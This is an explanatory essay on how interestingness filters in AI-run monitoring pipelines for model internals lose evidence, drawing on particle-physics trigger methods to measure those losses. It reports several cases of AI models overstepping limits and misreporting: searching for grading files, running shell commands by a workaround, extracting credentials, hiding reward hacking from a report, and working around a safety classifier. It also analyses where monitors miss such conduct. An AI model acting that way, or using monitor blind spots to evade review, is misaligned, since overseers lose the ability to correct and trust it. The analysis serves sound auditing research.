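# What interestingness filters discard when AI triages model internals for human auditors

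## Why filters stand between a measurement and its reader

Large language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots and agents, turn one piece of text into another through an enormous number of intermediate calculations. The model internals are the numbers these calculations produce, together with the learned weights used to produce them. Developers and outside auditors study them to try to learn what they can't tell from a model's answers, such as whether it recognised a safety test as a test. No team of people could read more than a small fraction of this material, so automated systems, often AI models themselves, go through it first and choose what a human auditor will look at. This sorting is called triage, and an interestingness filter is any step in it that keeps what looks notable and drops the rest.

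Particle physicists rely on a similar filter. The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN near Geneva, produce data far faster than anyone could store it, so an automatic filter discards nearly all of it within a second. Published results are based on the data that remains, and physicists have terms for how the filter affects their counts. Most of these terms apply to model internals with little change.

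### What there is to read inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. According to *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model whose weights anyone can download, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. One token therefore produces 327,680 numbers, and a reply of a thousand tokens, perhaps two pages of prose, produces about 328 million.

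Those numbers mean little individually. A single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The usual hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that represent them in activation space overlap. A feature is a direction or unit that tends to respond to one recognisable concept.

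The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction from a large dictionary that the SAE learns. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards a sum close to the original activation and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths end up at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. The largest had 34 million features, but in all three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to similar landmarks.

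An SAE makes a single token much easier to describe, but it adds a long dictionary that somebody has to interpret. The Qwen Team's dictionaries hold about 80,000 features per layer, or a little over 5 million for the whole model. An auditor who took ten seconds to read a one-line description of each feature would need about seven years of full-time work, and still wouldn't know what the model did on any particular occasion. Google DeepMind also had to store about 110 petabytes of data to build *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of such tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, the largest of which is about the size of the Qwen model.

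A sparse autoencoder (SAE) filters a model's activations before anyone sorts its output. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* keep the 50 or 100 strongest features at each layer and set the others to zero. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so an auditor who reads only their features misses up to 35% of it.

Auditors mostly hope to find evidence of things that a model does not put into words. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and security holes in computer code, though they warned against reading too much into the mere existence of such a feature. A model needs some representation of lying just to follow a detective story. Barez and colleagues add the harder job of verifying that a model lacks some capability, since tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present. Filtering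 matters most for this job, because a claim of absence depends on how likely the filter was to pass evidence of the capability if it existed, whereas a discovery only needs to get through the filter once.

### Events and triggers

Protons in the LHC travel in bunches, and two bunches cross inside each large detector 40 million times a second. Most of the protons miss one another, but in the collider's current run about 60 pairs collide in a typical crossing at ATLAS, one of its two general-purpose detectors. The detector's record of one crossing is called an event. A real-time system called the trigger selects which events to store. It keeps or discards each event whole because there is no time to separate the collisions.

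*The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026) describes two stages. In the first, custom electronics use coarse data on where particles deposited energy and whether any were muons, heavier relatives of the electron. This stage has less than 2.5 microseconds to decide whether to keep an event, and physicists can program it with up to 512 conditions, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024). It passes at most 100,000 events a second. Software on about 60,000 processor cores then reconstructs these events in much finer detail, typically within 300 milliseconds, and sends about 3,000 a second to permanent storage. *Performance of the ATLAS tau trigger in Run 3 and future prospects* (2026) gives the same rates. Roughly one event in 13,000 is stored, taking up 1.5 megabytes. Storing every event at that size would mean writing 60 terabytes a second.

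Physicists accept this because they learn nothing new from most collisions. Strassler (2011), a theoretical physicist writing for the public, describes a typical collision as a few low-energy sprays of particles, or a featureless splat. A collision that makes a Higgs boson or some hypothetical new particle might come once in ten billion, or once in ten trillion. To collect a few dozen of these, the collider has to produce far more collisions than anyone can record. The drawback is that an event the trigger passes over is, in Strassler's words, "lost for good".

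The two general-purpose experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CMS and ATLAS, now keep some data on collisions that their filters would once have discarded entirely. CMS records every collision in a reduced format, and ATLAS has a stream of miniature events of 4.5 kilobytes each, about a three-hundredth of the full size. Auditors of language models can in principle recover even more, because anyone who has saved the weights and the text can run the model again and recompute an activation that a filter dropped. But they need a reason to recompute it, and the filter has removed the most obvious one.

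### Efficiency, low and zero

Efficiency is the probability that a filter keeps an item, given what kind of item it is. Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity recall. For items of kind x it fixes, on average, how many reach the reader:

number kept = true number × efficiency

or, in symbols, K(x) = N(x) · ε(x). Someone who knows K and ε can divide one by the other and recover N.

*Stairway to discovery* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) uses this relation but splits the efficiency into two parts. Acceptance is the fraction of events whose particles pass through a part of the detector able to measure them, and efficiency in the narrow sense is the fraction of those events that the detector picks up. *Introduction to the LHC experiments* (2010) combines both into one number, the events used in the analysis divided by the events produced. This broad sense is more convenient for auditing.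 The same work first subtracts the background, meaning events of other kinds that are mistaken for the one of interest. The example below leaves background out.

Suppose a model contains 10,000 mechanisms, pieces of internal computation that each produce some behaviour. Of these, 9,000 handle grammar, 900 recall facts and 100 conceal information from the user. A filter determines which ones an auditor sees.

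| Kind of mechanism | True number | Efficiency | Number seen | Number after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 9,000 | 0.9 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Recall of facts | 900 | 0.5 | 450 | 900 |
| Concealment | 100 | 0 | 0 | no answer |

The raw list distorts the proportions of the first two kinds. Recall makes up 5% of what the auditor sees but 9% of what is there. An auditor who knows the filter's efficiency for each kind can correct this by dividing each count by that efficiency. Physicists generally estimate efficiencies from data by comparing a trigger with a looser one. For concealment, the relation is 0 = N × 0, which is true for any N, so the auditor can't tell whether there are no such mechanisms, 100 or a million. The list also shows no sign of a gap. The filter kept 8,550 of 10,000 mechanisms, and most people would find that overall efficiency of 85.5% reassuring.

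A class of items that a filter never keeps is a zero-efficiency region, and an auditor who sees no such items can't tell whether there are none or many. Even a low efficiency would tell the auditor more. If a model had 100 concealment mechanisms and the filter kept each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the auditor would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and a single example can start an investigation. With 300 mechanisms, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%, so an auditor who knew the efficiency and saw none could say with some confidence that there were fewer than 300.

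More data helps when a filter catches something only occasionally. If a trigger catches a rare process one time in a hundred, the process will show up once the collider has run for long enough, and a behaviour that an auditor's filter catches now and then will show up given enough transcripts. More data does not help in a zero-efficiency region, where the filter catches nothing. To see what is there, somebody has to change the filter or look at material that did not pass through it.

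An average efficiency can also include kinds of mechanism that the filter always discards, so how informative it is depends on how the mechanisms were divided into kinds. The efficiency of 0.5 for recall might mean that every such mechanism had an even chance of being kept, or that the filter kept all those that work in English and none of the equally common ones that work in other languages. Dividing 450 by 0.5 gives 900 either way, but in the second case the auditor doesn't know how the non-English half behaves, and the correction will be wrong for the next model if the proportions change.

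Physicists often limit their claims to the regions they can observe. *Stairway to discovery* describes the fiducial measurement, which covers only events whose particles fall where acceptance is high, and so avoids the theoretical uncertainty of extrapolating to the rest. Statisticians face the same problem when a study could never have sampled part of its target population. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) treats narrowing the claim as valid but warns that this answers a different question, and that anyone who then applies the answer to the whole population assumes the unseen part resembles the seen part. Statisticians can instead extrapolate from a statistical model, but then the conclusion about the unseen part comes from the model's assumptions. For an auditor, the fiducial claim would be "no concealment among the mechanisms this filter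 can detect", and extending it to the whole AI model would be an extrapolation.

### Four meanings of "interesting"

Where a filter's zeros fall depends on what its designers meant by interesting, and the word has at least four meanings in use.

An interestingness filter often works by matching data against a list. The conditions in a collider's first-stage trigger are such a list, and so are the prespecified concepts, including deception and unsafe behaviour, that Anthropic searched for in the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview. A list works very well for what is on it, but it discards whatever nobody thought to include. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025) describes triggers for specific known signatures as highly efficient but ineffective in broad searches for unknown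 phenomena. In *LHC physicists can't save them all*, an article in the particle-physics magazine Symmetry, CMS physicist Javier Duarte worries that triggers designed "with certain ideas in mind" may already have missed something.

Interesting can also mean rare. Symmetry's *physics beyond the imaginable* reports that more than 99.99% of LHC collisions show physics that was more exciting fifty years ago, and that physicists now want the one-in-a-billion exception. Gerlach and colleagues work on a trigger that scores each event by how unusual it looks compared with a random sample of collisions, without a list of particles to look for. Such a filter discards common events. That suits a collider, where physicists already understand the common events fairly well, but it suits a language model less, because some of the faults an auditor cares about may be habits. If a model flatters every user,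 no single instance of flattery looks unusual for that model.

In auditing, unlike in physics, "interesting" may mean "alarming". Auditors have little time, so it makes sense to show them the worst-looking cases first. The filter then drops whatever looks bland, including harmful behaviour with bland internals. This could happen. Anthropic found that, in an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview, directions associated with positive emotions were on average more active just before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps.

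The last meaning, "easy to explain", is the hardest to notice because it can be built into definitions. Barez and colleagues allow that a model may use concepts for which people have no words, but they reserve the term "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret. They also observe that most research concentrates on concepts humans readily understand, leaving others underexplored. The choice of examples adds to the effect. Templeton and colleagues chose their first examples, including the Golden Gate Bridge, because they were straightforward to interpret, and stated that they were not representative. A reader who remembers only those examples will think a model's internals are easier to interpret than they are.

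Real pipelines combine filters in several of these senses. An event passes the first stage of a trigger if it satisfies any one of the conditions, so a class of events is lost there only if every condition misses it. When steps run in sequence, however, a class is lost if any one step rejects all of it, because the efficiency of the whole chain is the product of the efficiencies of its steps, each measured on what the previous one let through. This is why CERN's *smarter decisions at the speed of collisions* argues that a search for unforeseen phenomena has to begin in the trigger itself, since a search of the stored data can find only what the trigger let through.

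## An AI-run filter on the internals of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic chained several such filters together while training Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April 2026 only to a small group of partners because the model was skilled at breaking into software. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and earns a score for each attempt. A transcript records one attempt, including the commands the model ran and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an automated pipeline that searched the activations behind these transcripts for signs of misconduct and sent the worst cases to human reviewers. Anthropic had not applied the method at this scale before.

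The company explains what each step of the pipeline did but gives no figures for what each step lost, so most of what follows about losses is inferred from the design.

### From a list of concepts to a flagged transcript

The pipeline began with a list of concepts that Anthropic had chosen in advance. The list included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts for each concept, and Anthropic used the pairs to find the SAE features that corresponded to it. Researchers then added notable features they had found while investigating individual transcripts.

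Misconduct missing from the list can still pass the filter if it activates a feature listed for another reason. Something close to this happened with a successor to the pipeline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one later model, reports that a boredom detector unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking. A coding agent had found the finished solution to its task in the history of the files it was working on, used it, and left this out of its final report. Anthropic does not mention whether its reward-hacking detector also flagged the episode. If it didn't, a shorter list would have missed the case.

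A list of worrying concepts can also omit the ones driving an episode. In an episode that Anthropic examined separately, a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed change, but the model had no credentials for signing. It eventually tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for security risks and data leaks was active, but so were features for persisting after a failure, changing approach and finding a reward. Those three are presumably active in much honest work too, so few people would list them as warning signs, and a filter using a list without them would miss an episode that activated only those three.

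All the features came from a single SAE, which Anthropic had trained on one version of the model, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The SAE has no feature for a concept that the model represents only in other layers, or for one that the SAE did not learn. The model also kept changing as its training continued, so a feature could gradually stop tracking its concept.

Anthropic ran the pipeline on periodic samples of transcripts. Sampling may well have dropped more material than any other step, but its losses are the easiest to correct for. A random sample keeps every kind of transcript at the same rate, so an auditor can scale the counts back up. Rare behaviour can still be absent by chance. If it occurs in one transcript in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. Behaviour that appears and disappears between two rounds of sampling won't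 be in either sample, however large the samples are.

For each feature and each sampled transcript, the pipeline kept one number, the feature's highest activation on any token:

score = max f(t), over all tokens t in the transcript

Using the maximum makes sense when the misconduct is a single command in a long session, since an average would dilute it. But the maximum ignores duration, so a feature that is moderately active throughout scores lower than one that spikes once. The maximum also tends to be higher in longer transcripts. Suppose that on any harmless token a feature has a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding some threshold, independently of the other tokens. A harmless transcript of 1,000 tokens then has about a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and one of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Without an adjustment for length, long transcripts would crowd out short ones, and Anthropic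 doesn't mention making one.

The pipeline flagged a transcript if its score was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a reference collection of scores. Anthropic doesn't specify what the set contained. If it came from the same training run, the threshold would flag about 1% of transcripts for each feature, however common the behaviour was. For example, if a model flattered the user in 5% of transcripts, the threshold would pass only a fifth of them, even if a flattery feature correctly ranked them all above the rest. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction q of transcripts, and q is more than 1%, the efficiency of its feature can be at most 0.01/q. A calibration set of only harmless transcripts avoids this ceiling, but building one requires knowing which transcripts are harmless.

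A longer list of features also flags more transcripts. If 50 features each flagged 1% of transcripts independently, about 40% of transcripts would have at least one flag. Real features overlap, which would lower the figure, but people still couldn't read that many transcripts.

### What Claude removed

A pipeline based on Claude, the model family that includes Mythos Preview, sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which a feature had been active for "uninteresting reasons", such as the model just reading about deception or writing a story in which a character deceives someone. Without a step like this, reviewers would probably have spent much of their time on fiction.

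The filter removed whole clusters. Suppose Claude groups 200 stories about fraud with three transcripts in which the model itself falsified an account, because they all use similar vocabulary. Removing the cluster would also remove those three transcripts.

The exemption for reading also causes problems because the pipeline uses a feature's maximum activation. A model might read a page about defeating a test and use the advice much later, with the feature activating more strongly during the reading. Anyone who asks why the pipeline flagged the transcript would then be told about the reading, which looks innocent.

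A filter that drops role-play might also drop real misconduct, because a model could commit it while treating its situation as a story or a simulation, and the transcript would then look like role-play. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's pipeline dropped such a transcript, but models have committed misconduct in this way. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason for raising the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

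Those incidents happened in tests, so a pipeline that reads training transcripts would not have found them. In training, a model is often right that its surroundings are artificial, which makes it easier to dismiss an episode as harmless. But the reward still reinforces the behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

Anthropic also doesn't specify what information Claude saw when it judged a cluster. If Claude relied mainly on the transcript text, the first half of the pipeline could select misconduct that had a suspicious internal signal but innocent-looking text, and the second half could then discard it. Auditors look inside models largely to find such cases. Anthropic trained both Mythos Preview and the Claude model that did the sorting, so the two may share blind spots.

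After the removals, the pipeline filtered the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the most concerning ones. Common but mild faults would be less likely to reach a reviewer. For example, a habit of slightly overstating results, present in thousands of transcripts, would probably rank below a single attempt to steal a password.

People can also disagree about what counts as concerning. In another episode, which Anthropic studied separately, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then planned a way for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it did so, although its text mentioned neither. A tool that turns activations into text described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around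 a check and did not show that the model thought this was wrong. A filter for signs of guilt might well drop this episode, even though a filter for circumvention would keep it.

### Three episodes that reached the reviewers

Anthropic published three of the pipeline's finds, "out of many more". In one, Claude Mythos Preview searched the file system for anything related to how its task would be scored and eventually found files containing the grading criteria. A feature that Anthropic labelled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.

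In another episode, the model was given a task in a web browser. It concluded that it couldn't finish with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands, which control the computer directly. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active while it considered and carried out this plan.

In the last episode, the task called for a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool to delete them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, yet a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it internally represented doing so as morally wrong, and that this behavior could carry over to more serious cases.

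These finds are good evidence that the pipeline was useful. In the first two, anyone who read the transcript closely would probably have noticed the commands, but the features were what singled out those transcripts from a very large number. The emptied files are stronger evidence for the value of examining internals, because a check of the finished work would have found nothing wrong. The episode also exposed a bug in the training task. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the pipeline revealed, though it never trained the model directly on feature activations.

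The filter's efficiency can't be calculated from the finds, because they include only items that got through. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts it sampled, how many it flagged or how many clusters it removed. Its account of the pipeline also doesn't mention any check on the removed clusters, such as having a person reread some of them. It made a modest claim for the three episodes, presenting them as case studies and as evidence that probing internals can be useful for monitoring. Its wider assessment of the model also drew on staff reports, automated behavioural tests and outside testers, any of which could catch something the pipeline had dropped.

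### How the losses multiply

The pipeline's steps run in sequence, so their efficiencies multiply. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 episodes of misconduct, all in transcripts the pipeline has already sampled. Each share is calculated from the episodes that reach that step.

| Step | Share kept | Episodes left |
|---|---|---|
| A feature on the list responds to the misconduct | 0.6 | 600 |
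| The activation is high enough for a flag | 0.5 | 300 |
| Claude does not remove the cluster | 0.8 | 240 |
| The filter judges the behaviour concerning | 0.7 | 168 |
| A human reviewer reads the episode and recognises it | 0.9 | 151 |

About 15% get through, although no step loses more than half of what reaches it. Flagging is the weakest step, so improving it could help most. Perfect flagging would double the total to 30%, while a perfect human reviewer would raise it only to 17%.

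Even so, 15% could be enough to discover a problem. If the model misbehaved in the same way ten times, and each episode had an independent 15% chance of passing the filter, reviewers would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one.

Clustering undermines that independence, because ten similar episodes are likely to end up in the same cluster. If Claude removes that cluster, all ten are lost. The share of 0.8 at that step could also hide a zero-efficiency region, if the missing fifth consists of kinds of episode that Claude always removes.

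Testing each step separately on the full collection of episodes and multiplying the efficiencies can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that half of all episodes have a strong internal signal and the other half have alarming text, with no overlap. A step that keeps only strong signals has an efficiency of 0.5 on the full collection, and so does a step that keeps only alarming text. The product is 0.25, but no episodes survive both steps. The product can also be too low. Suppose instead that half of the episodes are blatant and half are subtle, and that each of two steps keeps every blatant episode and, independently of the other step, a fifth of the subtle ones. Each step then has an efficiency of 0.6, and the product is 0.36, but 52% of all episodes survive both steps, including only 4% of the subtle ones.

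Anthropic red-teamed part of its training monitoring, meaning that testers deliberately tried to get bad behaviour past it. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview originally left the scope of this test unclear, and Anthropic corrected the document three days after publication to specify that the testers had worked on one key component, not the full system. Even if that component belongs to the activation pipeline, testing it can't establish how much information gets through the whole pipeline.

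### Later versions and monitors in production

Anthropic used much the same procedure for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, starting from a list of concepts and the SAE features that matched them. By June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5, it had replaced the SAE features with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. The probes covered areas of concern chosen in advance, including dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic ran them on every transcript for most of post-training, the phase that includes reinforcement learning.

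During that period, therefore, no transcripts were missed through sampling, and a concept no longer needed a matching feature in an SAE's dictionary. But the list remained, and a Claude-based pipeline still clustered and filtered the top-flagged transcripts before people reviewed the most concerning ones. Full coverage also produces more flags to sort, about twenty times as many if Anthropic had previously sampled one transcript in twenty. Unless reviewers read proportionally more, the automated steps have to discard a larger share than before.

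Anthropic also gave some of the sorting to an investigator agent, an AI system that uses auditing tools to examine another model, which it had introduced with Claude Opus 4.8. For Mythos 5, the agent mainly used an activation verbalizer, a model that turns an activation into a short text description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Anthropic instructed the agent to look for places where Mythos 5's internal representations were inconsistent with its stated reasoning.

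In one such case, the model was asked to search a knowledge base exhaustively. It ran one search, declared that there were no relevant papers and stopped. A probe for violated instructions flagged the transcript. The verbalizer's descriptions then suggested that the model had associated its situation with running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. Anthropic cautions that these descriptions can contain made-up details, and that a concept appearing in them doesn't prove that the model acted on it.

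The instruction to look for inconsistency is an interestingness filter too. If a model openly explained a bad plan and then followed it, there would be no inconsistency to find, and other monitoring would have to catch it. Anthropic ran the agent on concerning transcripts that the probes had flagged and on misbehaviour found elsewhere, so it also could not recover an episode that both routes had missed.

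For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review every transcript from its automated behavioural audit, a set of simulated situations designed to bring out misconduct. Another model then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what happened to those scores. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or higher meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made.

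Reviewing every audit transcript avoids the losses of a flagging step, but the published figure still loses information because it counts only transcripts that scored 6 or higher. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence of awareness of testing, as well as awareness with no apparent connection to the model's behaviour. In the published share, these transcripts count the same as those with no sign of awareness. Partly for such reasons, cheema argues that it is unclear how common awareness of testing was, and adds that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour.

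Anthropic has meanwhile begun to rely on internals outside training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a shift by Anthropic's interpretability team towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

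The team sees a growing need for such monitors because the main alternative, reading what a model writes, may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Other companies are working on similar tools. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells software for inspecting AI models, describes probes that detect reward hacking from a model's internals in real time. Work on measuring how much such monitors miss is less advanced. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers poorly understand how well they work and where they fail.

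## How physicists measure what a trigger throws away

For many kinds of particle, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations publish the fraction their triggers lose, often to within a few per cent, even though the lost events no longer exist. Anthropic's account of its pipeline gives no comparable figures. The collaborations measure these losses partly by reserving some of the trigger's capacity for events that serve only to test it, and partly by using particles that come in pairs. If one particle gets the event stored, physicists can check whether the trigger also selected the other.

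### A menu with a fixed budget

The CMS trigger has the same two stages as the ATLAS trigger. Its first stage has about 4 microseconds to decide and passes up to 110,000 events a second, according to *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026). Bunches actually cross closer to 30 million times a second than 40 million, because some bunch slots in the beam are empty.

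The trigger menu is a list of conditions, and meeting any one of them can get an event stored. Each condition requires one or more objects, such as a muon or a jet (a spray of particles from a quark or gluon), and sets a minimum for each, usually on transverse momentum, the part of the momentum at right angles to the beam. Physicists quote this minimum in GeV, a unit of energy; the mass of a proton is about 1 GeV. The menu for CMS's software stage had around 600 conditions in Run 2, the data-taking period from 2015 to 2018, and about 800 in Run 3, from 2022 to June 2026.

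*Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (2024) lists the main items of the 2018 menu with their rates. Some of these items are below. "Isolated" means the detector recorded little other activity around the particle.

| Item | Software threshold (GeV) | Events kept per second |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated muon | 24 | 230 |
| One isolated electron | 32 | 180 |
| Two taus | 35 each | 49 |
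| Missing transverse momentum | 120 | 49 |
| One photon | 200 | 16 |
| One jet | 500 | 16 |
| Whole menu | | about 1,600 |

The jet threshold is about twenty times the muon threshold, and the jet item gets a fourteenth of the rate. Ordinary collisions produce so many jets that CMS has room to keep only the most energetic ones.

All the items on the menu share one limit on the total event rate, so lowering the threshold for one leaves less of that rate for the rest. Very roughly, CMS gave a third of the 2018 rate to searches for new physics and a third to measurements, including those of the Higgs boson. The last third went to particles containing bottom quarks and to studies of the detector's performance. Many events satisfy several items, so a new item adds to the total only the events that no other item keeps.

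The trade-offs can be explicit. *Optimizing b-Jet Performance in the CMS High-Level Trigger with Run-3 Data* (2026) reports that in 2024 CMS loosened a four-jet trigger item aimed at pairs of Higgs bosons, gaining about 6% in efficiency in exchange for about 50 more events a second. According to *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020), ATLAS designed its Run 2 trigger menu mainly to hold the single-electron and single-muon thresholds near 25 GeV as collision rates rose, so that it would still store most events in which W and Z bosons decay to these particles.

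Checking the trigger also takes up some of its bandwidth. In Run 2, ATLAS used about 15% of its software stage's bandwidth for support triggers, which help measure efficiencies, estimate backgrounds and monitor the system. Each typically keeps only about one event every second or two, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024).

### Crossings kept whatever they contain

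The most direct check uses a zero-bias sample, a set of crossings chosen without regard to their contents. Physicists work out which of these crossings the ordinary trigger would have kept. For any kind of event they can recognise in the sample, the fraction kept is the trigger's efficiency for that kind of event.

CMS chooses its crossings at random. When the first stage of the ATLAS trigger finds a candidate electron or photon above 15 GeV, the system waits about 90 microseconds for the protons to travel once around the 27-kilometre ring, then records the next crossing of the same two bunches. The first collision doesn't affect what happens one turn later, so the choice still doesn't depend on the content of the recorded crossing. But pairs of bunches that produce more collisions set off the rule more often, so the sample represents each pair in proportion to its collisions, which a plain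 random sample would not.

Zero-bias sampling requires only that the choice of crossings be independent of their contents, which is easy to arrange, but the sample is small. ATLAS collects about 10 zero-bias events a second out of 30 million crossings. A process that occurs in one crossing in ten billion would happen every five or six minutes in the collider, but would appear in the zero-bias sample only about once in 30 years of continuous running.

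Finding no events of a certain kind in the sample is correspondingly weak evidence that none occurred. Ten million seconds of collisions would give 100 million zero-bias events. If none were of that kind, a physicist could say with 95% confidence that such events occur in fewer than 3 crossings per 100 million. That still allows nearly one such event a second, or nine million over the whole period.

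Zero-bias data are therefore best for studying common events. ATLAS used them to measure how many ordinary collisions each candidate trigger for missing momentum would let through, and CMS trains its anomaly triggers on them. To test new trigger software, ATLAS uses a compromise called the enhanced-bias sample, which contains about a million events collected through filters that deliberately over-represent the rarer types.

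### One event in a thousand

A prescale is a gentler way to thin out the data. The trigger first applies a loose condition and then keeps one in every N of the events that pass, so each kept event counts for N. In ATLAS, a prescale of N gives the item a probability of 1/N of being active in any event. If k events survive, then

estimated number = N × k, with an error of about N × √k

With a prescale of 1,000, 40 kept events represent 40,000, with a statistical error of about 6,300, or 16%. If the trigger had kept all 40,000, the error would have been about 200, or 0.5%.

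Operators change prescales while the beams circulate, because the collision rate falls as protons are used up, which leaves room for looser trigger selections. Each event is weighted by its prescale, so events from the same day can have different weights. The error on their weighted sum is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the trigger keeps 40 events at a prescale of 1,000 and later 100 events at a prescale of 200. The estimated total is 60,000 events, with an error of about 6,600, nearly all of it from the first 40 events.

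When an event satisfies two prescaled items, the number of events it should count for depends on whether the items' random choices are linked. With independent prescales of 100 and 50, the chance that at least one item keeps the event is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or just under 3%, so it should count for about 34 events. If the choices are linked so that the 1-in-100 events always fall among the 1-in-50 events, the chance is 2%, so it should count for 50. ATLAS can run prescales either way, and an analyst who confuses the two gets the wrong total.

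ATLAS uses prescales to cover the full range of jet energies. In 2022, its trigger item for a single jet above 420 GeV had no prescale and kept 42 events a second. A series of items with lower thresholds were each prescaled to between 1 and 4 events a second. Items with very low thresholds started from randomly chosen crossings, so that the first stage's threshold did not affect which events they kept.

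The ladder also lets physicists measure a stricter trigger's efficiency using a looser one. They take events that the looser trigger kept, in a range where it is known to keep everything, and count how many also satisfy the stricter one. If the looser trigger kept 2,000 events with a jet above 500 GeV and 1,980 of them satisfy the stricter condition, the stricter trigger is 99% efficient there. The prescale cancels because it reduces both counts by the same factor. ATLAS calls this the bootstrap method, since each trigger can serve as the reference for the next one up.

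Weights cannot recover a kind of event that never passes the loose condition. The trigger can also miss a rare kind by chance. If 1,000 events of some kind pass the loose condition at a prescale of 1,000, the trigger has a 37% chance of keeping none of them.

### Two muons from one Z boson

For muons, electrons and taus, physicists mostly use a method called tag-and-probe. The Z boson, a heavy particle that the LHC produces in large numbers, sometimes decays into two muons. Either muon can get the event stored, so physicists can use the other to test the trigger.

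The analysis starts from events stored by the single-muon trigger. Physicists pick a clearly identified muon that fired the trigger, the tag, and look for a second muon, the probe. They use the two muons' momenta to calculate the mass of the particle that would have produced the pair, and keep the pair if this mass is close to that of the Z boson. They then check whether the probe also satisfied the trigger. If 9,200 of 10,000 probes did, the efficiency is 92%, and the error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 10,000), or about 0.3%.

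Suppose the trigger catches each muon independently with a probability of 90%, and the collider makes 1,000 pairs. Both muons fire the trigger in 810 events, only one does in 180, and neither does in the remaining 10, which are lost. An analyst who counts each stored event once finds 810 successes in 990, or 82%, which is too low. The correct method is to use every muon that fired the trigger as a tag in turn. An event in which both fired then supplies two successful probes, and an event in which only one fired supplies one failed probe, so the count is 1,620 successes in 1,800 probes, or exactly 90%. The analyst gets the correct efficiency without seeing the 10 lost events, and can use it to calculate how many were lost.

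Tag-and-probe assumes that the trigger catches or misses each of the two muons independently. Suppose instead that half of the crossings are quiet and the trigger catches every muon in them, while the other half are crowded and it catches only 50%. Its true efficiency is 75%, but tag-and-probe gives 83%, because crowded events are more likely to lose the tag as well and so are under-represented among the probes. If the trigger were dead for a tenth of the time, those periods would produce no tags and the measured efficiency would not drop at all.

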